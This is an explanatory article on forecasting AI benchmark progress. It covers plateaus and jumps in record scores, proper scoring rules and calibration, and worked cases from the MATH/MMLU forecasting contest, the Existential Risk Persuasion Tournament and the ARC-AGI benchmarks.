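# Forecasting AI Capability Progress Through Plateaus and Jumps

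## What is forecast, and how a forecast is scored

AI capability forecasters predict what AI systems will be able to do, and how likely they are to do it by a given date. Survey researchers, forecasting websites and research institutes publish these forecasts, and governments and companies use them to plan. Most checkable forecasts are based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, on which researchers score AI models, usually by the percentage solved. Benchmark scores can barely change for a year or more and then rise by tens of points in a few months. This makes progress hard to predict. It also makes forecasts hard to grade, because a forecaster who missed a jump may have been careless or just unlucky. Grading methods come largely from meteorology, where forecasters assign probabilities to weather events and learn the outcomes within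 days.

### What people forecast

The simplest kind of forecast predicts a benchmark's frontier score, which is the best score any model has reached by a given date. An example is that the frontier score on some set of problems will be 60% on 31 December. Anyone can check such a forecast, but a score near 100% has little room to rise. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the policy institute RAND, that scores on leading benchmarks often approach the maximum within two years of the benchmark's release.

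A combined index gets around the ceiling on a single benchmark by pooling many benchmarks. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-curve that links a model's index value to its expected score. The curve rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off, so where it is steep, a small gain on the index corresponds to a large gain on that benchmark. The index can keep rising after models reach the top of older benchmarks, provided that harder ones still separate the models. However, a point on the index has no meaning by itself, and Epoch may revise the scale, so a forecasting question about the index needs a rule for revisions. *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, a question on the play-money betting site Manifold, settles on the latest official scores at the end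 of the year and allows for adjustment if the meaning of the numbers has changed.

A time horizon measures capability in hours of human work. If a model completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and fewer than half of the longer ones, its 50% time horizon is one hour. The research organisation METR publishes the most widely used series of these measurements. A time horizon is not capped at 100% as a benchmark score is, but measuring longer horizons requires longer tasks. Sarma and colleagues list time horizons among the indicators that governments could follow in real time.

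Other forecasters fix a level of capability and predict when it will be reached. Their answers depend heavily on how the level is worded. In a large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires firms to deploy the machines, it was 2116, 69 years later. Different framings of a single definition can move the answer by another ten to fifteen years. For a benchmark, forecasting the record score on a series of dates also forecasts when the record will reach a given level. This is because a record cannot fall, so "the record reaches 80% by the end of 2027" and "the record on the last day of 2027 is at least 80%" describe the same event.

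### Plateaus, jumps and steps

Take an invented benchmark whose frontier score, at the end of eleven successive quarters, runs as follows:

20, 22, 24, 24, 24, 25, 39, 41, 49, 57, 65

The record starts by rising two points a quarter. It then plateaus, moving only from 24 to 25 over three quarters. In the next quarter it goes from 25 to 39, when the old trend would have added two points. This is a jump, meaning a gain far larger than the recent trend would produce in the same time. The following quarter adds two points again, so at 41 a reasonable observer would say that progress had jumped once and returned to its old pace. After that the record gains eight points every quarter. The process behind the numbers has changed permanently, or at least for long enough that the old trend no longer describes the new data, which forecasters call a regime change. The evidence for it comes late, because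 at 49 the series is equally consistent with a second, smaller jump.

Real series have shown a similar pattern. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier of its index has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that training have gained 6 points a year.

Some of the unevenness comes from the timing of releases rather than the pace of research. A record changes only when somebody releases a model that beats it, so its graph rises in steps even if laboratories improve their systems a little every week. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index for roughly a year, and no later model has stayed there a third as long. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, published by The Decoder, reports that the lead changed hands 17 times after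 Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took it in February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks.

If a new leader arrived every seven weeks, a rise of 14 points a year would come in steps of about two points. With one new leader a year, the same rate of progress would look like twelve months without change followed by a 14-point jump. It is therefore worth counting releases before calling anything a plateau, since an unbroken record is little evidence of difficulty unless several strong new models, say half a dozen, have failed to beat it. The steps also add luck to any forecast with a deadline, because a launch that slips from late December to January lowers the year-end figure by a whole step.

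### Why one number is not enough

A forecast distribution gives a probability to every possible outcome. At one point, Manifold traders put 18% on a highest index score for 2026 of 165 to 170, 28% on 170 to 175, 26% on 175 to 180 and 8% on 185 or more, with under 4% on anything below 160. If the probability is spread evenly within each band, the median is near 174, and the middle 80% of the distribution runs from about 165 to 184.

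Suppose another forecaster has the same median, 174, but puts 80% probability on the range from 172 to 176. The result is 167. Both medians missed by seven points, but the traders had given a result this low a fair chance, while the other forecaster had almost ruled it out. The median alone doesn't show how much probability a forecaster gave to results far from it, which is what matters when progress is uneven.

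A bare number such as "174" also cannot be scored fairly unless the forecaster says whether it is a median or a mean. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that the measure of error has to match the task. Absolute error suits a forecaster who was asked for a median, and squared error suits one who was asked for a mean. The median and mean can differ a good deal when the distribution is lopsided.

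The shape of the distribution far from its middle matters as much as its width. Many forecasters use the bell-shaped normal curve. An alternative is the Student-t curve, which is also bell-shaped but has a setting, called the degrees of freedom, that controls how slowly its tails thin out. A t curve with three degrees of freedom can be scaled so that, like the normal curve, it has 68% of its probability within one "width" of the centre. The two curves are still similar at two widths, with about 5% of the normal curve and 10% of the t curve lying beyond. But the probability of a result at least five widths from the centre, in either direction, is about 1 in 1.7 million under the normal curve and just under 1% under the t curve, some 16,000 times higher. A distribution like this t curve, in which remote outcomes are much likelier than under a normal curve of similar width, is called fat-tailed.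 A forecaster can get fat tails from a formula like this one or by mixing several models.

### Three scores

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The standard treatment is Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005), a technical report that most later work cites in its 2007 journal version. They call a rule proper if forecasters expect no other report to score better than the distribution they believe, and strictly proper if they expect every other report to score worse. AI forecasting relies almost entirely on three strictly proper rules.

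The Brier score is for yes-or-no questions. With p the stated probability, and y equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if not,

Brier score = (p − y)²

Lower is better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, or of the probability density, the height of the curve at that point, if the outcome is a continuous quantity:

log score = ln p(y)

Higher is better. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is for numerical quantities. Let F(x) be the probability that the forecast gave to an outcome of x or less. Then

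CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

where the term 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the outcome y turned out to be x or less, and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. The formula looks worse than it is. Every threshold x poses a yes-or-no question ("will the result be x or less?"), the expression in brackets gives the Brier score on that question, and the integral adds those scores up over all thresholds.

Published scores are not always directly comparable, because papers use different signs and scales. Gneiting and Raftery treat all scores as rewards, which makes their Brier score and CRPS negative. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, treat scores as penalties and report that most recent work does the same. Gneiting and Raftery also add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the Brier score. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the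 Brier score, while Metaculus uses the log score.

An invented example illustrates all three. A forecaster assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the year-end record on some benchmark being 50%, 60% or 70%. The Brier score requires a yes-or-no question, so we use whether the record reaches 70%, which the forecaster gives a probability of 0.3.

| Result | Log score | Brier score, "reaches 70" | CRPS, in points |
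|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −1.61 | 0.09 | 7.3 |
| 60 | −0.69 | 0.09 | 1.3 |
| 70 | −1.20 | 0.49 | 5.3 |

In the bottom row, the log score is ln 0.3 and the Brier score is (0.3 − 1)². For the CRPS, the forecast gave a probability of 0.2 that the result would be at or below any threshold between 50 and 60, and 0.7 for any threshold between 60 and 70. The result was above all of these thresholds, so the score is 10 × 0.2² + 10 × 0.7², which is 5.3. Someone who had forecast only "60" would have scored 10, because the CRPS of a single number equals its absolute error. The CRPS can therefore be used to compare people who give distributions with people who give one figure.

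The scores differ in how they treat near misses. Suppose a second forecaster swaps two of the probabilities, putting 0.5 on a result of 50 and 0.2 on 60, and keeps 0.3 on 70. If the result is 70, the log score and the Brier score are the same as before, but the CRPS rises from 5.3 to 7.4 because this forecaster put more weight on the value furthest from the truth. Whether distance should count is an old dispute. Some hold that only the probability close to the true value should matter, while atmospheric scientists, as Gneiting and Raftery report, have argued for scores that are sensitive to distance. For a benchmark record the second view has some appeal, because 60 is a better guess than 50 when the answer is 70.

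They also differ in how hard they punish a shock. A forecaster who gave zero probability to what happened gets a log score of minus infinity, and no later success repairs the average. Even short of that the penalty is steep. Measure the outcomes in the widths used above and compare the normal curve with the t curve. When the result lies one width from the centre, the t curve does worse by 0.18. When it lies five widths out, the t curve does better by 7.5, enough to pay for about forty of those small losses. The CRPS is gentler, since for a remote outcome it grows only in step with the distance. So a ranking of forecasters over a period with one big jump can depend on which score the judge picked, and it is best to pick before the results are in. (Weighted scores that stress extreme outcomes exist as well.)

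### Why an honest forecast scores best

For the Brier score the argument takes two lines. Suppose that a forecaster believes the chance is q and states p. By the forecaster's own reckoning,

expected score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on the forecast. The first is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so reporting a probability other than the one you believe increases your expected penalty by (p − q)². For example, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.3 but reports 0.1 to sound decisive increases their expected penalty by 0.04.

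Some scoring rules that look sensible reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. If the penalty is the absolute difference between p and y instead of its square, the expected penalty is q + p(1 − 2q). When the forecaster's belief q is below one half, this is smallest at p = 0, so a forecaster who thinks the chance is 0.3 does best by stating that the event is impossible.

Gneiting and Raftery tested such a rule on 16,015 real forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, made 48 hours ahead with a set of five model runs. The typical error was 1.55 times the spread among the runs, so the forecasts were overconfident. They turned each forecast into a normal curve centred on the average of the runs, set its width by multiplying the spread by a factor, and looked for the factor that gave the best mean score. The best factor was 1.62 under the CRPS and 2.41 under the log score, both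 of which correctly widen the forecasts. Under a "linear" score, which uses the predicted density itself instead of its logarithm, the best factor was 0.05, so forecasters trying to maximise that score would narrow already overconfident forecasts to a twentieth of their width.

Forecasters often publish only a range, which Gneiting and Raftery recommend scoring with the interval score. With the sign flipped so that lower is better, the score is the width of the interval plus, if the result falls outside it, a penalty proportional to the miss. For an 80% interval, the penalty is ten times the miss. If the result is 75, an interval from 50 to 70 scores 20 + 50 = 70, while a more cautious interval from 40 to 80 scores 40. If the result is 65, the narrower interval scores 20 and the wider one still scores 40.

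### Calibration, coverage and sharpness

A score combines calibration and sharpness into one number, and it helps to look at them separately. A forecaster is calibrated if outcomes match the stated probabilities in the long run, so that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. The equivalent for intervals is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside intervals meant to contain, say, 80% of them. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are. It depends only on the forecasts, so one can measure it before the outcomes are known. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) state the aim as being as sharp as possible, subject to calibration.

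They also ran a simulation that shows why checking coverage alone can mislead. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew a centre at random and then drew the outcome from a normal curve around it. The "ideal" forecaster knew the centre. The "climatological" forecaster ignored it and gave the same long-run distribution every time. The "unfocused" forecaster knew the centre but put half the probability on a copy of the curve shifted one unit up or down at random. The last, named after the meteorologist Hamill, chose at random among a forecast that was too high, one that was too low and one that was too wide. The table gives their results, with the log score signed so that higher is better.

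| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | −1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | −1.52 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | −1.53 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | −1.75 | 0.78 |

The four forecasters have nearly the same coverage, but they differ in interval width and on both proper scores, which rank them in the same order. The AI counterpart of the climatological forecaster is someone who knows the average yearly gain on a benchmark and quotes a range around it every January, ignoring what the laboratories are about to release. Such a person's forecasts may be perfectly calibrated over many years and still not be very useful.

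To check whether forecast distributions are too narrow or too wide, Gneiting and colleagues calculate the share of the distribution that lay below each outcome. For a calibrated forecaster, these shares spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they cluster at both ends, the distributions were probably too narrow, and if they cluster in the middle, too wide. A cluster at only one end indicates bias, which in AI forecasting would usually mean that progress kept exceeding the forecasts or kept falling short of them.

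Judging a forecaster's calibration takes many outcomes. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals miss one time in five. An overconfident forecaster whose "80%" intervals really hold half of the outcomes is only two and a half times as likely to miss, so a single miss is weak evidence. Ten questions give better evidence but can still mislead. The calibrated forecaster will catch six or fewer of the ten outcomes about 12% of the time, and the overconfident one will catch seven or more about 17% of the time. These figures assume that the ten results are independent, which they seldom are in AI. Ten benchmark records at the end of the same year may all belong to the same two or three models, so one unexpectedly strong release can make every interval miss at once.

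The field also has few resolved forecasts, which Sarma and colleagues count among its main weaknesses. People who answered the survey with a median of 2116 are unlikely to live to see that forecast scored. So far, only forecasts of benchmark records, index values and time horizons that came due within months or a few years can be scored.

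## MATH and MMLU, 2021 to 2025: results outside the forecast range

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, opened a contest to forecast progress on four AI benchmarks. A year later, in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022), he told a workshop that progress on one of them, a mathematics test, had been much faster than the forecasters predicted.

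### The contest

Steinhardt's research group wanted forecasts of the record scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks test language models. MATH consists of problems from high-school mathematics contests, without answer choices. The record was 6.9% when the forecasting contest opened, while computer science undergraduates who tried the problems scored between 40% and 90%. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. Guessing gets about 25%, and OpenAI's GPT-3 had reached 44% without special training. The other two benchmarks test vision. Something Something v2 tests video recognition, and the "robust" version of CIFAR-10 measures how many small pictures a model labels correctly after someone has altered them to fool it.

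The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform whose regulars earn money for accurate probabilities. Between 60 and 70 people took part on each benchmark, and each gave a full probability distribution. The pay was modest, since a $5,000 prize pool per benchmark covered all four years, or about $20 per person for each yearly question.

For MATH, the combined forecast had a median of 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt, whose group had released the benchmark, thought the predicted progress was surprisingly fast. At least one person had told the group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. The benchmark's creators had also found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size. According to the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, they concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as bigger models.

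### The results of June 2022

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, robust | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals, far into the upper tail. According to Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters had thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. The two vision results were somewhat out in the tails, but the crowd had given those values a reasonable chance. A calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals would miss two or more of four independent results about 5% of the time, so bad luck is a possible but weak explanation.

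The MATH figure came from a single paper. Google researchers published Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) puts the record before Minerva at 7%. If Google had published a day later, the crowd's median would have been nearly 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low. The forecasters would still have misjudged the pace of research, but the error would not have appeared in the scores until 2023. The MMLU miss didn't depend on a single day, since DeepMind's Chinchilla model had set that record in March.

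### Why the forecasts were so far off

One explanation is that forecasters had no trend to extend, because by mid-2021 researchers had tested little besides GPT-2 and GPT-3 on MATH. But scarce data calls for a wide distribution, and the crowd gave a narrow one near the score at the time. There was also a precedent for a big jump on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, where the record rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's publication. Mathematics may be especially prone to jumps, because a model that becomes reliable at arithmetic and basic algebra can suddenly solve many problems that depend on them.

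New methods also played a large part. Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, described what Google had done differently with Minerva. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting that became popular only in 2022. Its extra training text included web pages with their formulas intact, which earlier data collections had often filtered out. The researchers also had the model attempt each problem many times and took the most common answer. This works because there are many ways to get a problem wrong and few ways to get it right, so correct attempts are more likely to agree. Taking the most common answer added almost 17 points, and going from 62 billion parameters to 540 billion added another 7.

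Minerva would still have scored about 33% without the majority vote, so no single technique accounts for the miss. A forecaster in 2021 could hardly have predicted this combination, but could have left some probability for improvements they couldn't name.

Hypermind's software may have worsened the misses by capping how wide a distribution could be. Eli Lifland, a contestant, complained that the limits seemed arbitrary and made the forecasts much narrower than they should have been. (In *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022*, he reports finishing 70th of 146 in the first round despite missing badly on two questions.) Lifland gave a 40% chance that, without the cap, his 90% interval for MMLU would have contained the result. For MATH, he hadn't used the full width allowed, and he thought 50.3% would very likely have been above his 95th percentile anyway. The cap might therefore explain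 part of the MMLU miss, but not much of the MATH miss.

The low pay doesn't explain much either. Steinhardt separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, about $2,500 to forecast MATH performance in 2026. The group used software without a cap. Minerva's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

### What thin tails cost

The MATH result shows how much a forecaster can lose by ruling out surprises. In a hypothetical example, two forecasters both centre their distributions on 12.7% with a scale of 5 points, but one uses a normal curve and the other uses a fat-tailed Student-t curve with 2 degrees of freedom. If anything, the 5-point scale is generous, since the normal curve leaves a 7% chance of a score above 20%, which the real crowd thought extremely unlikely.

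The result of 50.3 lies z = (50.3 − 12.7)/5 = 7.52 scales above the centre. The log scores are

normal: −ln(5√(2π)) − z²/2 = −2.53 − 28.28 = −30.8

Student-t: −ln 5 − 1.5 ln(2 + z²) = −1.61 − 6.10 = −7.7

The penalty grows with the square of the distance under the normal curve, but only with the logarithm of the distance under the t curve. The probability of a score of 50.3 or more is about 1 in 37 trillion under the normal curve and about 1 in 116 under the t curve, which makes it unlikely but plausible under the latter.

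For the CRPS, standard formulas give

normal: 5 × [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π] = 34.8

Student-t: 5 × [√(2 + z²) − π√2/4] = 32.7

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at z and Φ is the share of it that lies below z. The table adds what happens if the result lands exactly on the forecast.

| | Normal | Student-t |
|---|---|---|
| Log score, result 50.3 | −30.8 | −7.7 |
| Log score, result 12.7 | −2.53 | −2.65 |
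| CRPS, result 50.3 | 34.8 | 32.7 |
| CRPS, result 12.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The two forecasters' CRPS differs by only 2.1 points, or 6%, because both centred their forecasts nearly 38 points from the actual result and the CRPS mostly measures that distance.

The t curve's fat tail worsens the log score by at most 0.23 on any question, when the result is exactly one scale from the centre. On MATH it improves the score by 23.1, enough to offset a hundred such losses. Under the CRPS, the fat tail worsens the score by at most 0.35 points, when the result is exactly at the centre, but the improvement on MATH offsets only six such losses. A bigger shock wouldn't help much, because the t curve's CRPS advantage stays below 2.8 points however far the result is from the centre. A forecaster judged on the CRPS therefore has much less reason to worry about jumps.

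These calculations don't limit benchmark scores to the possible range of 0% to 100%. The normal curve puts 0.6% of its probability outside that range and the t curve puts 6.5% there, nearly all of it below zero. Cutting off the impossible part and scaling up the rest improves the t curve's log score from −7.71 to −7.65 and lowers its CRPS by about half a point. The normal curve's scores hardly change, and the comparison comes out the same. A record also can't fall, so scores under 6.9% were impossible too. The normal curve puts 12% of its probability there and the t curve puts 18%. A sensible forecaster would use a distribution that starts at the current record and has a long upper tail.

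### The second year

Steinhardt entered his own forecasts for June 2023 on 17 July 2022, after a one-hour exercise with his research group. For MATH, extending the past year's rate of gain would have given 85%, but progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a big early gain, and 60% of that rate gave 71%. The group also listed possible improvements to Minerva and guessed how much each would add, which again led to about 71%, with a 12% chance that nobody would make significant progress. Steinhardt settled on a slightly higher median of 73%, partly because his earlier forecasts had been too low and partly because the Metaculus crowd median was 74%. He gave a 10% chance to a result below 55% and a 10% chance to one above 90%. For MMLU, his median was 82%, with the middle half of his distribution between 77% and 89%. Hypermind's medians at the time were 64.1% for MATH and 72.5% for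 MMLU.

The results were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's distributions. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he ranks Metaculus slightly ahead of himself and Hypermind last. The MATH result fell within Hypermind's fairly narrow range, but the MMLU result was again far outside its range. The MMLU miss is hard to excuse because Steinhardt had pointed out in July, four weeks before the forecasts closed, that combining the strengths of two existing models, Chinchilla and Minerva, would already give 74.2% on MMLU. That was above Hypermind's median for a year later.

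The Metaculus crowd may have later overcorrected. On the page for *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the crowd forecast shown with the 69.6% result has a median of 76.3%, which is higher than the crowd's median in July 2022. The middle half of the forecast runs from 70.7% to 79.5%, so the result fell just below it.

Steinhardt guesses that the experts' forecasts were better partly because they put in more effort. The gloomy expert opinions he had in mind in 2022 came from hallway conversations, whereas a year later he was judging written probabilities from people with a small financial incentive to be right. He adds that experts who volunteer forecasts may be better than those who don't. The timing must also have helped, because anyone forecasting in mid-July 2022 had just seen the MATH record jump by 43 points. Two questions are very little evidence, as Steinhardt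 acknowledges, especially since both records came from versions of one model, OpenAI's GPT-4.

He also checked whether his forecast had been right for the reasons he gave. By his rough estimate, about 11 points of the MATH gain came from GPT-4 being larger and better trained, and 8 from fine-tuning it to write solutions step by step, while having less mathematical training text took away about 1 point. He had listed most of these factors in his forecast, but had forgotten that bigger models usually come with more training data and that a new model can be worse than the old one in some respects.

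The MATH score also depended on the contest's rules. The paper that reported the 69.6% described a better way of choosing among a model's answers, which added about 10 points, but the researchers had trained it on data that the contest didn't allow. With those points, the result would have been near Steinhardt's 70th percentile instead of his 41st. By August 2023, a version of GPT-4 that could run code had reached 84.3%, and readers of Steinhardt's review disagreed about whether a model with such a tool should count. Another reader had skipped the MMLU question in two forecasting contests because they had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

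Better benchmark forecasts didn't necessarily mean better forecasts of what the models could be used for. As Planned Obsolescence points out, machine-learning experts surveyed in mid-2022 expected it to be years before AI could write a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do it within months of the survey.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise from June to October 2022, a tournament on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. It had 172 questions and 169 participants (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Of the participants, 80 were experts in one of the subjects and 89 were superforecasters, people selected for an excellent record in past forecasting tournaments. They made forecasts, debated them in teams, and could then revise them.

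By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the outcomes of four AI questions. QuALITY is a reading-comprehension benchmark. The last row concerns AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
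|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The benchmark figures appear to be the probabilities that forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the one reached. A calibrated forecaster's figures would be spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so a single 21% or 25% is not unusual, but every figure in the table is below 50%. If the four questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would get four figures of 20.1% or less, as the superforecasters did, about once in 600 tries, and four below 50%, as the experts did, once in 16. The questions weren't independent, because advances in language models drove all four results, so the evidence of bias is weaker than that. It is still much stronger for the superforecasters than for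 the experts.

Some of the superforecasters' error can be traced to Minerva. Steinhardt notes that their first-round forecasts for MATH in 2024 had a 95th percentile of only 55%, when Minerva had already reached 50.3% or was about to. They raised their forecasts in later rounds, and one participant cited the results of Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". The experts may have started higher simply because they heard about Minerva in time. Their final median for 2024 was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's, but their 95th percentile was 95% and his was 97.5%. He thinks inexperienced forecasters tend to make their 95% intervals too narrow.

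Both groups also expected companies to spend far less on training than some observers did. Their median forecasts for the most expensive training run of 2030 were around $100 million to $180 million, while Planned Obsolescence argued in 2023 that the figure would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. Anyone who expected so little spending would naturally have expected slower progress too.

Over all 38 questions, however, the Forecasting Research Institute found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, not a statistically significant difference. A comparison group of educated members of the public was 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant.

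The experts forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters but were no more accurate overall, partly because they did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against a median forecast of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Plants that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Because the experts had predicted faster technical progress in both fields, their lead on the AI questions may reflect general optimism as much as knowledge of the subject.

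Individuals in both groups also failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute partly attributes this to the choice of questions, many of which concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Even then, there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

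## ARC-AGI, 2019 to 2026: years near zero, then rapid gains

In 2019 François Chollet, then a Google engineer, published ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to test how well a machine learns something new. General-purpose language models scored close to zero on it for four years, then passed 75% within months. Harder versions followed in 2025 and 2026, and scores on each went through the same pattern in less time than on the one before. A forecaster has to decide whether AI ability stalled and then jumped, or whether steady growth in ability can produce the same pattern.

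### The puzzles and the scores

Each task in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows pairs of small coloured grids. A hidden rule, such as removing everything except the largest shape, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. The rule changes from task to task, and a solver typically gets only two to six example pairs, according to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026). People still do well. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the benchmark's yearly competition, two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and at least two members of the public solved each task in ARC-AGI-2.

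ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. Its score depends on efficiency as well as success. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, a model that completes a level earns (human actions ÷ model actions)², capped at 1, and later levels count for more. The human figure is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needs ten times as many actions as that player earns 1% for the level.

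According to ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 and its GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, scored 75.7% within the foundation's cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. But special-purpose programs were already well above zero in 2020, when the winner of a contest solved about 20% of the private tasks, and the best system in the 2024 contest reached 55.5%. A forecaster tracking the record score would have seen a fairly gradual rise if these programs counted, but a leap if only general models did.

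The table gives the best scores by developers' own models on the later versions, along with their log-odds, which are explained below.

| Benchmark | Date | Developer | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | OpenAI | 3.0% | −3.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | Anthropic | 37.6% | −0.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 | Google | 84.6% | +1.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | OpenAI | 92.5% | +2.5 |
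| ARC-AGI-2 | September 2026 | OpenAI | 95.0% | +2.9 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Anthropic | 0.50% | −5.3 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 9 July 2026 | OpenAI | 7.78% | −2.5 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 24 July 2026 | Anthropic | 30.16% | −0.8 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 2 September 2026 | OpenAI | 62.7% | +0.5 |

OpenAI first reported the 95.0% score, and ARC Prize's *Results* page now lists it. The two latest ARC-AGI-3 scores come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

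### How steady growth can look like a jump

A simple model gives each AI system an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and links them to the score by an S-curve:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

A system whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α controls how quickly the score changes around that point. It is high if the tasks are about equally hard, because a system that can solve one of them can soon solve most of them. Rearranging the formula gives

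ln(score/(1 − score)) = α(C − D)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score. A score of 1% has log-odds of −4.6, 50% has 0, and 99% has +4.6. If ability grows by a fixed amount g every month, the log-odds rise in a straight line, by αg a month. The score itself rises at a rate of

αg × score × (1 − score)

which is αg/4 when the score is 50% but only about αg/100 when it is 1%.

Suppose the log-odds start at −5 and rise by 1 every month. The monthly scores, in percent, are

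0.7, 1.8, 4.7, 11.9, 26.9, 50.0, 73.1, 88.1, 95.3, 98.2

The score rises 4 points in the first two months and 46 points in the two months after it reaches 26.9%, although ability grows at the same pace throughout. If a new record came only every three months, observers would see only the scores 0.7%, 11.9%, 73.1% and 98.2%.

The flat stretches at either end are called floor and ceiling effects, and they hide real differences between models. In ARC Prize's results up to 20 November 2026, ten models are tied at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, but their scores on ARC-AGI-2 range from 89.2% to 95.8%. At the low end, a model can do fairly well on ARC-AGI-2 and score almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3. Inception's Mercury 3 Preview scores 61.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 0.17% on ARC-AGI-3, and xAI's Grok 4.5 scores 52.6% and 0.32%.

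Scores on new benchmarks usually start near the floor because designers look for tasks that current models fail. An early plateau is therefore partly the designers' choice, and its length depends on how far above current ability they set the difficulty. General models took about five years to pass 60% on ARC-AGI-1, eleven months on ARC-AGI-2 and a little over five months on ARC-AGI-3.

### How well the curve fits

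The log-odds of the ARC-AGI-3 scores from March, 24 July and September rose at a nearly steady pace, by 1.1 a month over the first four months and 1.0 a month over the next six weeks. In percentage points, the gains were about 7 and 25 a month, which looks like a sharp acceleration.

In a small backtest, extending the log-odds line from the March launch gave better forecasts for 2 September than extending the percentage scores in a straight line. On 9 July, when the record was 7.78%, the log-odds method would have given a forecast of 27%, and the straight line 12%. On 24 July, the forecasts would have been 65% and 40%. The actual figure was 62.7%. But one release by Anthropic moved the log-odds forecast by nearly 40 points in those fifteen days.

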